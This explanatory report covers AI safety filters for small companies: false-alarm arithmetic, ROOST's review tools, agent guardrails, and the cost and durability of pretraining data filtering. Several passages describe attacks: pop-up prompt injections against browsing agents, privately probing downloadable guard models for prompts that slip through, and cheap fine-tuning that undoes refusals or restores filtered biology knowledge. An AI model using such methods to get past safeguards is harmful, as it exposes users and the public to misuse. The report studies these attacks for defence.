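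Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, which is about 9%. In general,

share of flags that are correct = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Because h is so small, even a tiny f produces more flags than all the harmful requests put together.

Benchmark scores don't show this because benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful material than ordinary traffic does. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 99% of this filter's flags would be correct and its F1 would be 97%. In the homework company's traffic, the same filter has an F1 of 16%.

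Real filters can be worse. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports that a voice filter from the game company Roblox, which covers 30 languages, catches 61% of violations at a 1% false-positive rate. On the same million requests, it would raise 10,600 flags, of which 610, or 6%, would be correct.

At three minutes each, reviewing 10,940 flags takes 547 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work. A firm with no reviewers can't do that, so the software has to act alone. The firm should limit it to actions that do little harm when a flag is wrong, such as refusing one message and inviting the pupil to rephrase it. If the software suspended the account or told the school that a pupil was planning violence, it would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

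Repeated flags are better evidence than a single flag. If false alarms were random, a harmless pupil who sent ten messages would have only about a 0.01% chance of getting three or more flags. But false alarms cluster, because a pupil who studies chemistry all term may trigger the same mistake every week. Three flags are therefore a good reason to look at an account, but not to close it automatically.

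Adding a second filter helps more. Suppose a model that reads a written policy checks all 10,940 flags, keeps 95% of the correct ones and removes 90% of the false alarms. About 1,900 flags would remain, nearly half of them correct, and the extra checks would cost less than $3. These numbers are invented and assume that the two filters make different mistakes. OpenAI combines two filters in this way for subjects such as biology and self-harm.

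The company could also raise its threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more real cases. For self-harm, it should probably accept the extra false alarms, since each may only mean showing a pupil a helpline number.

### ROOST's tools for handling flags

Someone still has to read the remaining flags, and ROOST's software is mainly for that person. ROOST launched in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs*. Its Model Community collects other organisations' detection models, including gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral; ROOST deliberately doesn't build new ones. The community also collects ready-written policies that a company can adapt, including a set from OpenAI on teenagers' safety that would save the homework company some work.

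ROOST also maintains two programs, Osprey and Coop. Osprey, which the chat company Discord first developed, applies rules to events as they happen. For example, a rule could hold messages from an account that contacts 50 strangers in a minute. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* says Osprey handles over 50 million events a day at companies like Bluesky. Coop puts flagged items into queues for people with different roles to review, and sends reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

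Coop began as a startup's commercial product. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 and rebuilt it so that organisations could run it themselves, according to its *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Version 1.0 came out in June 2026, and more than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews.

The best example of a small user is Kyodo, a messaging platform with six reviewers. In ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), Kyodo puts its costs at $260 a month, all for servers, and says this is 60% less than the alternatives. Its team handled about 5,600 cases in one week and made 19 reports to NCMEC in under two weeks. Before Coop, staff had to file every report by hand. ROOST has an interest in presenting a satisfied customer, though it admits that Kyodo struggled with incomplete documentation and needed volunteers' help to get started.

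Human review would cost far more than the software. Even at one minute per case, reviewing 5,600 cases a week would take 93 hours and cost about $2,800 at $30 an hour, compared with $60 for the servers. Kyodo's users have sent an average of nearly 7 million messages a week over two years. A filter that checked every message and wrongly flagged 1% would have produced almost 70,000 false alarms a week, more than a team of six could have reviewed.

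Some free tools are closed to companies without reviewers. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a classifier that works with Coop and detects previously unseen child sexual abuse material. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that OpenAI provides it free to approved organisations, which must have a way to review flagged material and report it. A company that installs Coop but has no reviewers therefore doesn't qualify. These requirements are fair, given what the material is and how often filters are wrong.

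### Tools for agents

A filter that reads only text can miss an agent's most harmful actions, and chat filters rarely recognise instructions that attackers hide in web pages. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested existing guard models on fake pop-ups that try to mislead an agent while it browses. Llama Guard 3's vision model caught 4% of the attacks, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which is built to detect prompt injection, caught 2%. An older version of Prompt Guard caught 33%, but more than half of its flags were false alarms.

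It is safer to limit what the agent can do. Nvidia's OpenShell is free, open-source software that restricts a running agent from outside the model. The clinic could let its booking agent reach only the calendar, and the limit would hold even if the model followed a hidden instruction. Gibson (2026) reports in *Tech giants raise the AI safety bar* that OpenShell is now broadly available and that developers can extend it to chips from Arm and Intel. The clinic would still need someone to decide what the agent may access.

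Other projects are less accessible to small companies. The table separates what companies could use in late 2026 from what they could only read about.

| Project | State | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia OpenShell | Released | A boundary around an agent |
| Nvidia Sentry | Part of a design that needs Nvidia's BlueField-4 processors | A separate monitor that can stop an agent within milliseconds |
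| SAFE, from the Open Secure AI Alliance | A proposal open for comments | Confidential sharing of incidents and near misses |
| Red Hat's asago | A community announced in August 2026 | Software to connect existing safety tools and put written policies into practice |

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a Linux Foundation project whose members share defensive tools for software and agents. Mistral, one of its first members, released Shieldstral. In August, Kerravala (2026) wrote in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* that the alliance had introduced SAFE guidelines, but the alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still lists SAFE as a request for comments. If SAFE works, a startup could learn from another firm's accident and avoid a similar one.

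Red Hat's asago project would connect existing AI safety tools for people who aren't safety experts. Red Hat's safety architect, Stuart Battersby, told IT Brew in *Red Hat launches 'asago' open-source community* that good tools now exist but organisations are slow to turn a written policy into working settings. Small companies certainly have this problem, but asago's collaborators include Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM Research, which have their own experts, so it is too early to know whether a ten-person firm will find it easy to use. Grace Trinidad, an analyst at the research firm IDC, advised against assuming that any one of these groups' approaches is better than another. A small company could reasonably let others try asago first and limit its own agent's permissions now.

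### Do free filters create false security?

Some experts think giving filters away could make companies feel safer than they are. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, reports an objection from David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Anyone, including an attacker, can download gpt-oss-safeguard, run it on a private computer and try hundreds of thousands of prompts until one gets past. The attacker can then send that prompt to a company's product, and the company sees only one message, which looks harmless. A prompt found this way may also work against other models whose weights are secret.

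OpenAI's own figures give the objection some support. In a chat test where a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI doesn't intend gpt-oss-safeguard for chat, so the test doesn't measure how easily someone could get it to ignore a policy. But the result isn't reassuring for a product meant to follow the policy and ignore the user's instructions.

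John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, worries that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's safety standard, one company's view of safety could crowd out others, because any standard reflects the values of whoever made it. A model that reads a customer's own policy partly addresses this, since the customer decides what counts as harmful. But busy companies will copy ready-made policies, and nobody knows how much such a model still relies on what it learned in training.

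When Nolan asked OpenAI for a response, the company pointed to its announcement and technical report, which present the model as one layer among several and acknowledge its limits. Mistral's Pierre Stock argues more directly for openness: "A guardrail only gets better when the community can push on it." Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute similarly expects some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager of Oxford argues that determined attackers will succeed anyway, and says his group found by accident a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. Free filters are still useful against less determined users.

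Trager's argument works well for the homework company, whose most likely attackers are bored fourteen-year-olds. It works badly for a company that fine-tunes a model for biologists, because that company's main concern is a single determined attacker. It shouldn't rely on a filter that the attacker can practise on privately.

For most small companies, though, keeping a filter's weights secret wouldn't remove the false sense of security. Young's new prompts got past most of the guard models with ordinary office language, and writing them didn't require the weights. A company that trusts a 91% benchmark score is at more risk from that trust than from the filter being freely available. It can estimate that risk by testing the filter with 50 prompts of its own.

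## Can dangerous knowledge be filtered out of training data, and at what price?

A company that fine-tunes a model for biologists and then publishes the weights can't protect the model with an output filter, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without one. The model's trained refusals come with the weights, but a few hundred steps of further training usually remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

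Training data filtering avoids this problem, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. Refusals and input filters only suppress knowledge the model still has. They can plausibly work only while the developer controls and monitors the interface, according to *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

The homework company can at most choose a model whose developer filtered its training data, but a startup that trains its own model for biologists has to decide whether to pay for filtering.

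### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), is the best evidence on filtering for language models. EleutherAI's article of the same name accompanies it. The researchers, from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions. To avoid handling real weapons information, they filtered "proxy" knowledge, meaning virology and genetics that is close to the dangerous subjects but fairly harmless in itself.

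The filter had two steps. First, a program searched every document for 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had picked out of about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subjects. The program accepted any document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total. Then a small classifier trained on 198,000 labelled examples scored how likely each document in the remaining 8% was to contain the unwanted knowledge.

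The keyword search is cheap, but it also flags many ordinary medical texts. The list includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so an article about how vaccines work could easily contain two of its terms. The classifier is meant to keep such articles in the training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tried several versions of the filter. The strictest used only the keyword list and discarded every document it caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. A milder version added the classifier in the final stage, where it discarded 5.0% of documents and replaced them with science documents that the classifier had cleared.

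| Training data | Proxy questions, multiple choice | Proxy questions, each answer judged separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list, plus classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on either set of proxy questions. The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they had to judge each answer separately. On multiple choice, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because the listed options give clues. Filtering barely changed the models' general ability.

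The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted the attack for up to 10,000 training steps. AISI describes filtering as more than ten times as effective as defences added after training. Those defences mostly hide knowledge, so a little more training brings it back, while a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

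Filtered models also withstand harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text, the models gained none of the dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after training to scramble a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, quickly wore off under the same fine-tuning. A small company that fine-tunes a filtered model on algebra is therefore unlikely to give it dangerous knowledge of biology by accident.

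The main limit of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous text that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of an AI model and gave the models each question with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

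Filtering also seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other teams have filtered out toxic text and sometimes produced models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because rudeness, or a willingness to help with anything, doesn't depend on precise facts from a small part of the data. If the homework company's problem is sexual text, a filtered model would help little, and the company would still need an output filter.

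### Why Anthropic didn't use its most accurate classifier

A classifier gets expensive if it is large and has to read everything. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while reading a token with a finished classifier takes about two. Filtering therefore adds roughly

extra computing = e × k / (3N)

as a share of the training bill, where e is the share of the data that the classifier reads, k is its number of parameters, and N is the number of parameters in the new model. A classifier as large as the model would add a third to the bill if it read everything. One a hundredth of the size would add 0.3%. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier was small and read only 8% of the documents, so the formula gives about 0.2%.

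Anthropic faced this problem when it tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. The most accurate method, giving a written set of rules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, reached an F1 of 0.96 but cost too much to run on the whole corpus. Anthropic instead used a much smaller model that it had fine-tuned on labelled examples, which reached an F1 of 0.94.

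Even a fairly small model is expensive to run at this scale. At 7.5 cents per million tokens, the price given earlier for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, processing the 550 billion tokens used in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $41,000. Processing 10 trillion tokens, a more realistic amount for a leading developer, would cost $750,000.

To measure the effect, Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without. Filtering lowered accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed

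(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of the model's lead over guessing. At this setting, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in any of their tests of harmless abilities, including prose, code and ordinary chemistry and biology. That is a good result for usefulness and a modest one for safety, because two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. The unfiltered model also knew very little to begin with, so it is hard to say what the same filter would do to a stronger one.

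The expensive classifier also did badly at filtering real training data. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second check after the small one, the model they trained did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the AI-written documents they had used to test the classifiers were too unlike real training data. A developer that chooses a filter by its F1 can therefore choose the wrong one and not find out until it has trained a model.

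### What each part costs

One complete *Deep Ignorance* training run cost about $63,000 in computing, at $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip. The $63,000 does not include the cost of filtering.

The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or $11,500, and 18% as many hours as the training run took. O'Brien and colleagues put the whole process at only 0.83% of the computing used in training, which would cost about $500, but they count arithmetic operations, and chips are rented by the hour. About 70% of that computing went into preparing examples and training the classifier, which another developer could reuse. The chips were probably underused for much of the filtering run, since keyword search doesn't need them, and a startup could save money by doing that step on ordinary processors.

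Labels can cost far more. *Deep Ignorance* relied on WMDP, an existing collection of papers and test questions whose makers reported spending over $200,000 on it. A developer worried about biology can apply to use the same collection, but one worried about a less studied subject may have to pay experts to label examples. AI can do some of this work. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used AI models to label the examples for a filter that removes medical knowledge. However, medical text is easy to recognise, and deciding which virology papers are dangerous takes more judgement.

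When a filter discards harmless documents by mistake, the model can lose useful science. The strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded 8.4% of the main training documents. Setting the classifier to discard only documents it rated more likely harmful than not reduced that to 0.94%. So nearly nine tenths of what the strict filter removed, or about 31 million documents, was probably harmless by the classifier's own estimate. Scores on general tests barely changed, but those tests don't measure how well a model helps with vaccine research. A startup that sells to biologists would lose the material its customers care about.

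Rathi and Radford reduce this loss by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their filter can hide the phrase "insert the catheter" and keep the rest of the page. When both methods remove the same amount of medical knowledge, token filtering leaves the model with more knowledge of biology.

Finding out whether a filter worked can be the most expensive part of filtering. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*. At $4 an hour, that would pay for seven or eight complete runs. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. Testing on small models first is cheaper, but it helps only if the large model behaves the same way.

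The code for the *Deep Ignorance* filter is public, so a startup that copied it for a model of the same size might pay about $12,000 on top of its $63,000 training run. Developing a filter for a new subject could easily cost several hundred thousand dollars. Nearly all of that cost is fixed, so who should pay it matters most to small developers.

### AISI's protein models

Protein language models could also help someone misuse biology. They learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers typically release the models' weights and have preferred data filtering as a safeguard.

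*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of that safeguard by AISI and several partners. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left different sets of viral proteins out of the data. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the entries.

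The filter worked as intended, especially in the larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 when viral proteins were left out of the training data. For other proteins, the gain was about 0.23 with or without the filter. But the protection was uneven. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the measured loss on a related test.

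Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours and $79 on one H100 GPU. UK AISI therefore calls the safeguard effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

This looks much worse than the *Deep Ignorance* result, but the difference is in how hard it is to get the data, not in the price of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks on the language models would cost only about $50.

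| | Language models in *Deep Ignorance* | AISI's protein models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Computing for the attack | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Data for the attack | Text that someone with expertise has to find and select | Mostly in public databases |

O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good text for such an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help. They had a ready-made collection because they used harmless proxy knowledge. Protein sequences, by contrast, already come in the form the model needs. The two studies also measure different things, answers to factual questions in one and predictions about sequences in the other.

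For biological models, a filter is a fairly weak barrier against anyone who knows how to fine-tune. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it, and adds that language models can now help people remove the safeguard. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, also doubt that filtering is enough for models that anyone can download and modify.

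Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the model, or to the data needed to restore the filtered knowledge. Their results give some support to controlling data, because the models mostly needed examples from a virus family to do well on that family. Restricting new dangerous data could therefore protect future models, but it would do nothing about sequences already public.

### Does filtering still work on larger models?

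In experiments so far, filtering has had more effect on larger models, which is evidence against the concern that they might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found this trend in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained with the token filter, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With a filter that removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion parameters.

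Those figures measure how little a model knows before anyone attacks it, and are a weaker guide to how hard it is to teach the model what was filtered out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one did. A model with a ninth as many parameters needed 130,000 tokens.

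The gap between 100,000 tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* is probably mostly due to differences between the tests. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it has learned enough facts to answer difficult questions. Anyone comparing claims about tamper resistance needs to know which test each claim is based on.

Glarou and Jaggi also found a way to make filtering harder to undo. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens instead of 100,000 to undo the filtering, over 20 times as many, though in their smallest model the amount only tripled. The method hurt performance in biology slightly more than filtering alone, and 2 million tokens is still only about twenty novels. But the method needs no new data and little extra computing.

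None of these later experiments used a language model larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter one in *Deep Ignorance*. The one result on a much larger model comes from OpenAI, which tested a form of filtering on gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, and found it ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. They think the details of a filter may matter a great deal, but developers usually publish too little to show why one filter worked and another didn't. Rathi and Radford want tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters, since the trend could reverse in models that can learn a subject from a handful of examples.

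### Is filtering a poor bargain?

Anthropic looked into filtering as a protection against chemical and biological weapons, but chose to rely on classifiers for its own models. Removing only very specific information had little effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful to scientists. Models that can search for information also depend less on what they learned in training.

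The *Deep Ignorance* results partly address this problem. The models lost most of the proxy knowledge but kept their general abilities, perhaps partly because of the replacement documents. But exam questions are a poor test of whether a model is still useful in a laboratory. Casper and colleagues also conclude from the research so far that filtering out a whole scientific field lasts better than filtering out a niche topic, which is much the same problem Anthropic describes.

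Anthropic's choice is sensible for a hosted model. Its classifiers add about 1% to the computing bill, and the company can update them when someone finds a new attack, whereas it can't change a training filter until it trains the next model. An open-weight model loses its classifiers as soon as somebody downloads it. Without filtering, the remaining protection is the model's trained refusal, which a few hundred steps of further training can remove, so even an imperfect filter may be worth paying for.

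The objection about searching applies to both kinds of model. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person who can find the dangerous text may not need the model's help. That is true if the model only repeats a passage, but it is less convincing for an agent that can read fifty papers and combine them.

Fine-tuning is cheap, which is another reason to doubt filtering, as O'Brien and colleagues largely concede. Anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run several thousand. The filter mainly stops people who lack the right data or have never fine-tuned a model. That probably includes most people who might misuse a model, but not a well-funded group with its own biologists.

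Some researchers also worry that a model must learn about a danger to recognise it and refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their medical models to refuse health questions. The model with the token filter refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary questions. The model with the document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The difficulty seems to come more from crude filters than from filtering itself.

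A developer may be able to offer different users different levels of knowledge from the same model. Roland and colleagues built models in which each sensitive subject, such as virology, has its own removable part. The developer trains the model once, removes the virology part before publishing it, and can keep the full version for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Supporting five versions cost a fifth as much as training five separate models on filtered data. The method also worked much better than ordinary filtering when only some of the data had labels, which could reduce what developers pay experts to label it. In a small test, the removed knowledge was about as hard to restore as with filtering, though the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of it.

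*Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment techniques, argues that a government could use the classifiers that filter out dangerous knowledge to remove historical events or political views from training data. If the altered data were public, other developers might train on it without knowing. Publishing the filter's rules and a count of what it removed would make such removals easier to detect, but a full list of the removed documents would give attackers the collection they need.

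People can also overestimate how safe a "filtered" model is. Commenting on O'Brien's summary in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one reader worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. The reply was that open-model developers had published little about filtering. What they do publish may concern other harms. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for personal data and adult content, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future training. A small company that wants a model without dangerous biology knowledge needs to ask which subjects the developer removed and whether anyone has tried to restore them.

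A startup that trains its own biology model and plans to publish the weights should probably filter the data, since copying an existing filter costs much less than training the model. Before release, it should also test the filtering by fine-tuning a private copy on the removed material. If $80 of computing is enough to make that copy dangerous, the startup should keep the weights private and check who uses the model.

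## Who should pay for filtering that small companies cannot afford?

Copying an existing filter adds about $12,000 to the cost of a small training run, but most startups never pretrain a model. The homework company would have to train a new model to remove virology from its chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues quote the first *International AI Safety Report*, which calls this "prohibitively expensive for most actors".

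Most startups therefore depend on a small group of organisations. *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), says that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. Many of these are modified versions of far fewer base models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the products built on it, and the same is true of a good filter.

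### Three ideas about who should pay

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou described costs that fall on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller, such as the smoke from a factory chimney. Economists now call these costs externalities. A factory that doesn't pay for the damage makes too much smoke, and Pigou's remedy was to tax the smoke.

Small AI developers are an extreme case. In a hypothetical example, a $12,000 filter that lowers the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 20,000 is worth $50,000 to society. But a startup with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so the filter is worth only $25 to its owners, even if a court would certainly hold the startup liable for the whole disaster. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit won't make it buy the filter.

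Paul Samuelson set out the theory of public goods in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). A public good, as *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) defines it, is available to all, and one person's use leaves no less for others. In simplified form, it is worth producing when

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ > C

where each b is one user's benefit and C is the total cost. A single user will pay only if its own b is larger than C, and even then it may wait for someone else to pay. A labelled copy of the web has this problem, because a thousand developers can use it as easily as one.

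Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposed putting liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. If 1,000 startups all use one small base model, its developer can filter the data for $12,000, or $12 per startup. Training their own filtered models of that size would instead cost the startups about $75,000 each, or $75 million in total.

### What each possible payer can do

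| Possible payer | What it can see | What it can change | Likely cost | How it might evade a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of web data, such as Common Crawl | Every page it collects | Labels on pages, or the pages themselves | About $80,000 in computing per subject, plus expert labels | Make the labels optional |
| Developer of a base model | All its training data | The data, before pretraining | $12,000 for a small model, far more for a large one | Call the data "filtered" without saying how |
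| Site that distributes models | Weights, documentation, download counts | Which models it offers, and to whom | About $80 in computing to try restoring a small model's knowledge | Let modified copies return under new names |
| Cloud host | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Whom it rents to | Staff to check customers | Say that customers' data is private |
| Deployer | Its users' messages | Its choice of model and its own filters | A few hours | Never ask what the developer removed |
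| State | What companies report | Funding, definitions, rules | A few hundred thousand dollars per subject | Pay for the launch but not the upkeep |

Developers of base models fit Calabresi's rule best, since only they both see the data and decide what the model learns. Özcan and colleagues give developers the primary responsibility for safeguards in open-weight models. Tse and colleagues conclude that publishing a model's weights shifts the burden of safeguarding back to pretraining. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped produce Tse and colleagues' framework, so at least one of the likely payers has accepted the principle.

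A developer that pays alone may achieve little, though. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek freely released R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. If one company filters its data and a rival releases an unfiltered model, anyone who wants the missing knowledge can download the rival's model.

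The duty should also depend on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues recommend intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well below them. A startup that pretrains a small general chatbot may therefore need no filter, but one with the best virus model in the world needs a filter even if it has only twelve employees.

Common Crawl seems a poor place to require filtering, even though many developers start from its free archive of web pages. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, came from it, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024). But Common Crawl is a tiny nonprofit financed by its founder, Gil Elbaz, and it earns nothing from the models. It serves researchers in many fields and deliberately leaves cleaning to its users. Alphabet,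 Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have their own crawlers, so a duty on Common Crawl would miss some of the richest developers.

Such a duty could also be hard to enforce. Common Crawl says it honours publishers' requests to remove articles, but research has found otherwise, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

Cloud hosts can see too little of what their customers are training. The main *Deep Ignorance* training run took about 15,750 chip-hours, or 80 chips for eight days. Orders of that size are routine for a large host, which can't tell from them whether the customer is training on cookery or virology. AISI restored the missing knowledge in its largest protein model with at most 20 hours on one chip, which no host would notice.

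Sites that distribute models can do more, and Tse and colleagues call them the natural point for controlling access to open models. Running an $80 test on all 200,000 text models would cost $16 million, but testing the 100 most widely copied base models would cost $8,000 (larger models would cost more per test). Copies are the weak point because, as Tse and colleagues note, an original model's restrictions don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified version.

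Deployers can prevent other harms, such as sexual text reaching a pupil, at the lowest cost, but they can influence training data only by choosing between models. If enough of them asked developers what they had removed from the data, filtering would become a selling point. Most startups, however, have no reason to care whether a homework chatbot knows virology.

### Labelling the web once for everyone

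Someone could filter or label a public collection of web pages once, so that developers wouldn't each have to do it themselves. The nearest example so far is Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a free collection of 23.6 billion pages from Common Crawl with labels for topic, quality and difficulty. Labelling them took about 90,000 chip-hours, or $360,000 at $4 an hour. Essential AI expects this one-off cost to be spread out as other people use the collection.

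Its labels don't identify dangerous content. The labels released with *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) come a little closer. They cover over three billion documents and include a five-step scale for inappropriate or harmful content, but the scale covers harm in general, so a developer couldn't use it to pick out dangerous virology. The most accurate *propella-1* model needs about 10 chip-hours per million documents, which costs $41,000 per billion.

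A filter for one dangerous subject would be cheaper to run, because a keyword search could clear most pages first. In *Deep Ignorance*, it cleared about 92%. If the same share held for Essential AI's 23.6 billion pages, a classifier would have to read 1.9 billion, at a cost of about $80,000. Expert examples might add $200,000, the amount WMDP reports for its own, bringing the total for a new subject to around $280,000. If the filter saved fifty developers $20,000 each, they would save $1 million in total, but none of them would pay $280,000 alone to save $20,000.

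For biology, the filter and the examples already exist, so a shared corpus would save a developer only about $12,000. Public money would achieve more on a dangerous subject that has no public filter.

A filtered copy of the web would also be of little help to a startup that trains on protein sequences. Public databases already record which organism a protein comes from, so leaving out viral sequences takes almost no computing.

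### What happened when LAION had to clean its data

The nearest precedent for cleaning a shared corpus is LAION-5B, a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. The nonprofit LAION built it from Common Crawl's data, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION (2023) pointed out in its takedown notice that it had run its own filters for illegal material before releasing the list.

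Thiel (2023), an outside researcher at Stanford, found suspected child sexual abuse material in the dataset that those filters had missed. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* describes the method, which was mainly to compare hashes, short codes that act as fingerprints of image files, with those of known abuse images. The team didn't view the images, and a Canadian child protection centre confirmed matches where it could, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts had validated 1,008.

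LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Stanford sent the first list of hashes two months later, and the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, then sent larger ones. LAION removed 2,236 links, or 0.00004% of the total, and published a clean version on 30 August 2024, after the dataset had been offline for more than eight months.

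LAION (2024) credits these groups and Human Rights Watch, which reported private images of children. All of them are nonprofits or academic researchers. The partners LAION names include no company that had trained on the data, so most of the people who cleaned the dataset had not profited from it.

Two details matter for any shared corpus. First, LAION could match the lists without opening any suspect links because it had computed fingerprints of its images in early 2023 for a study of a different problem. Without them, it would have had to download the images again. Second, the abuse images had stayed in the dataset even though LAION's own automatic score rated most of them more than 95% likely to be unsafe, so a shared corpus can't rely on labels that developers are free to ignore.

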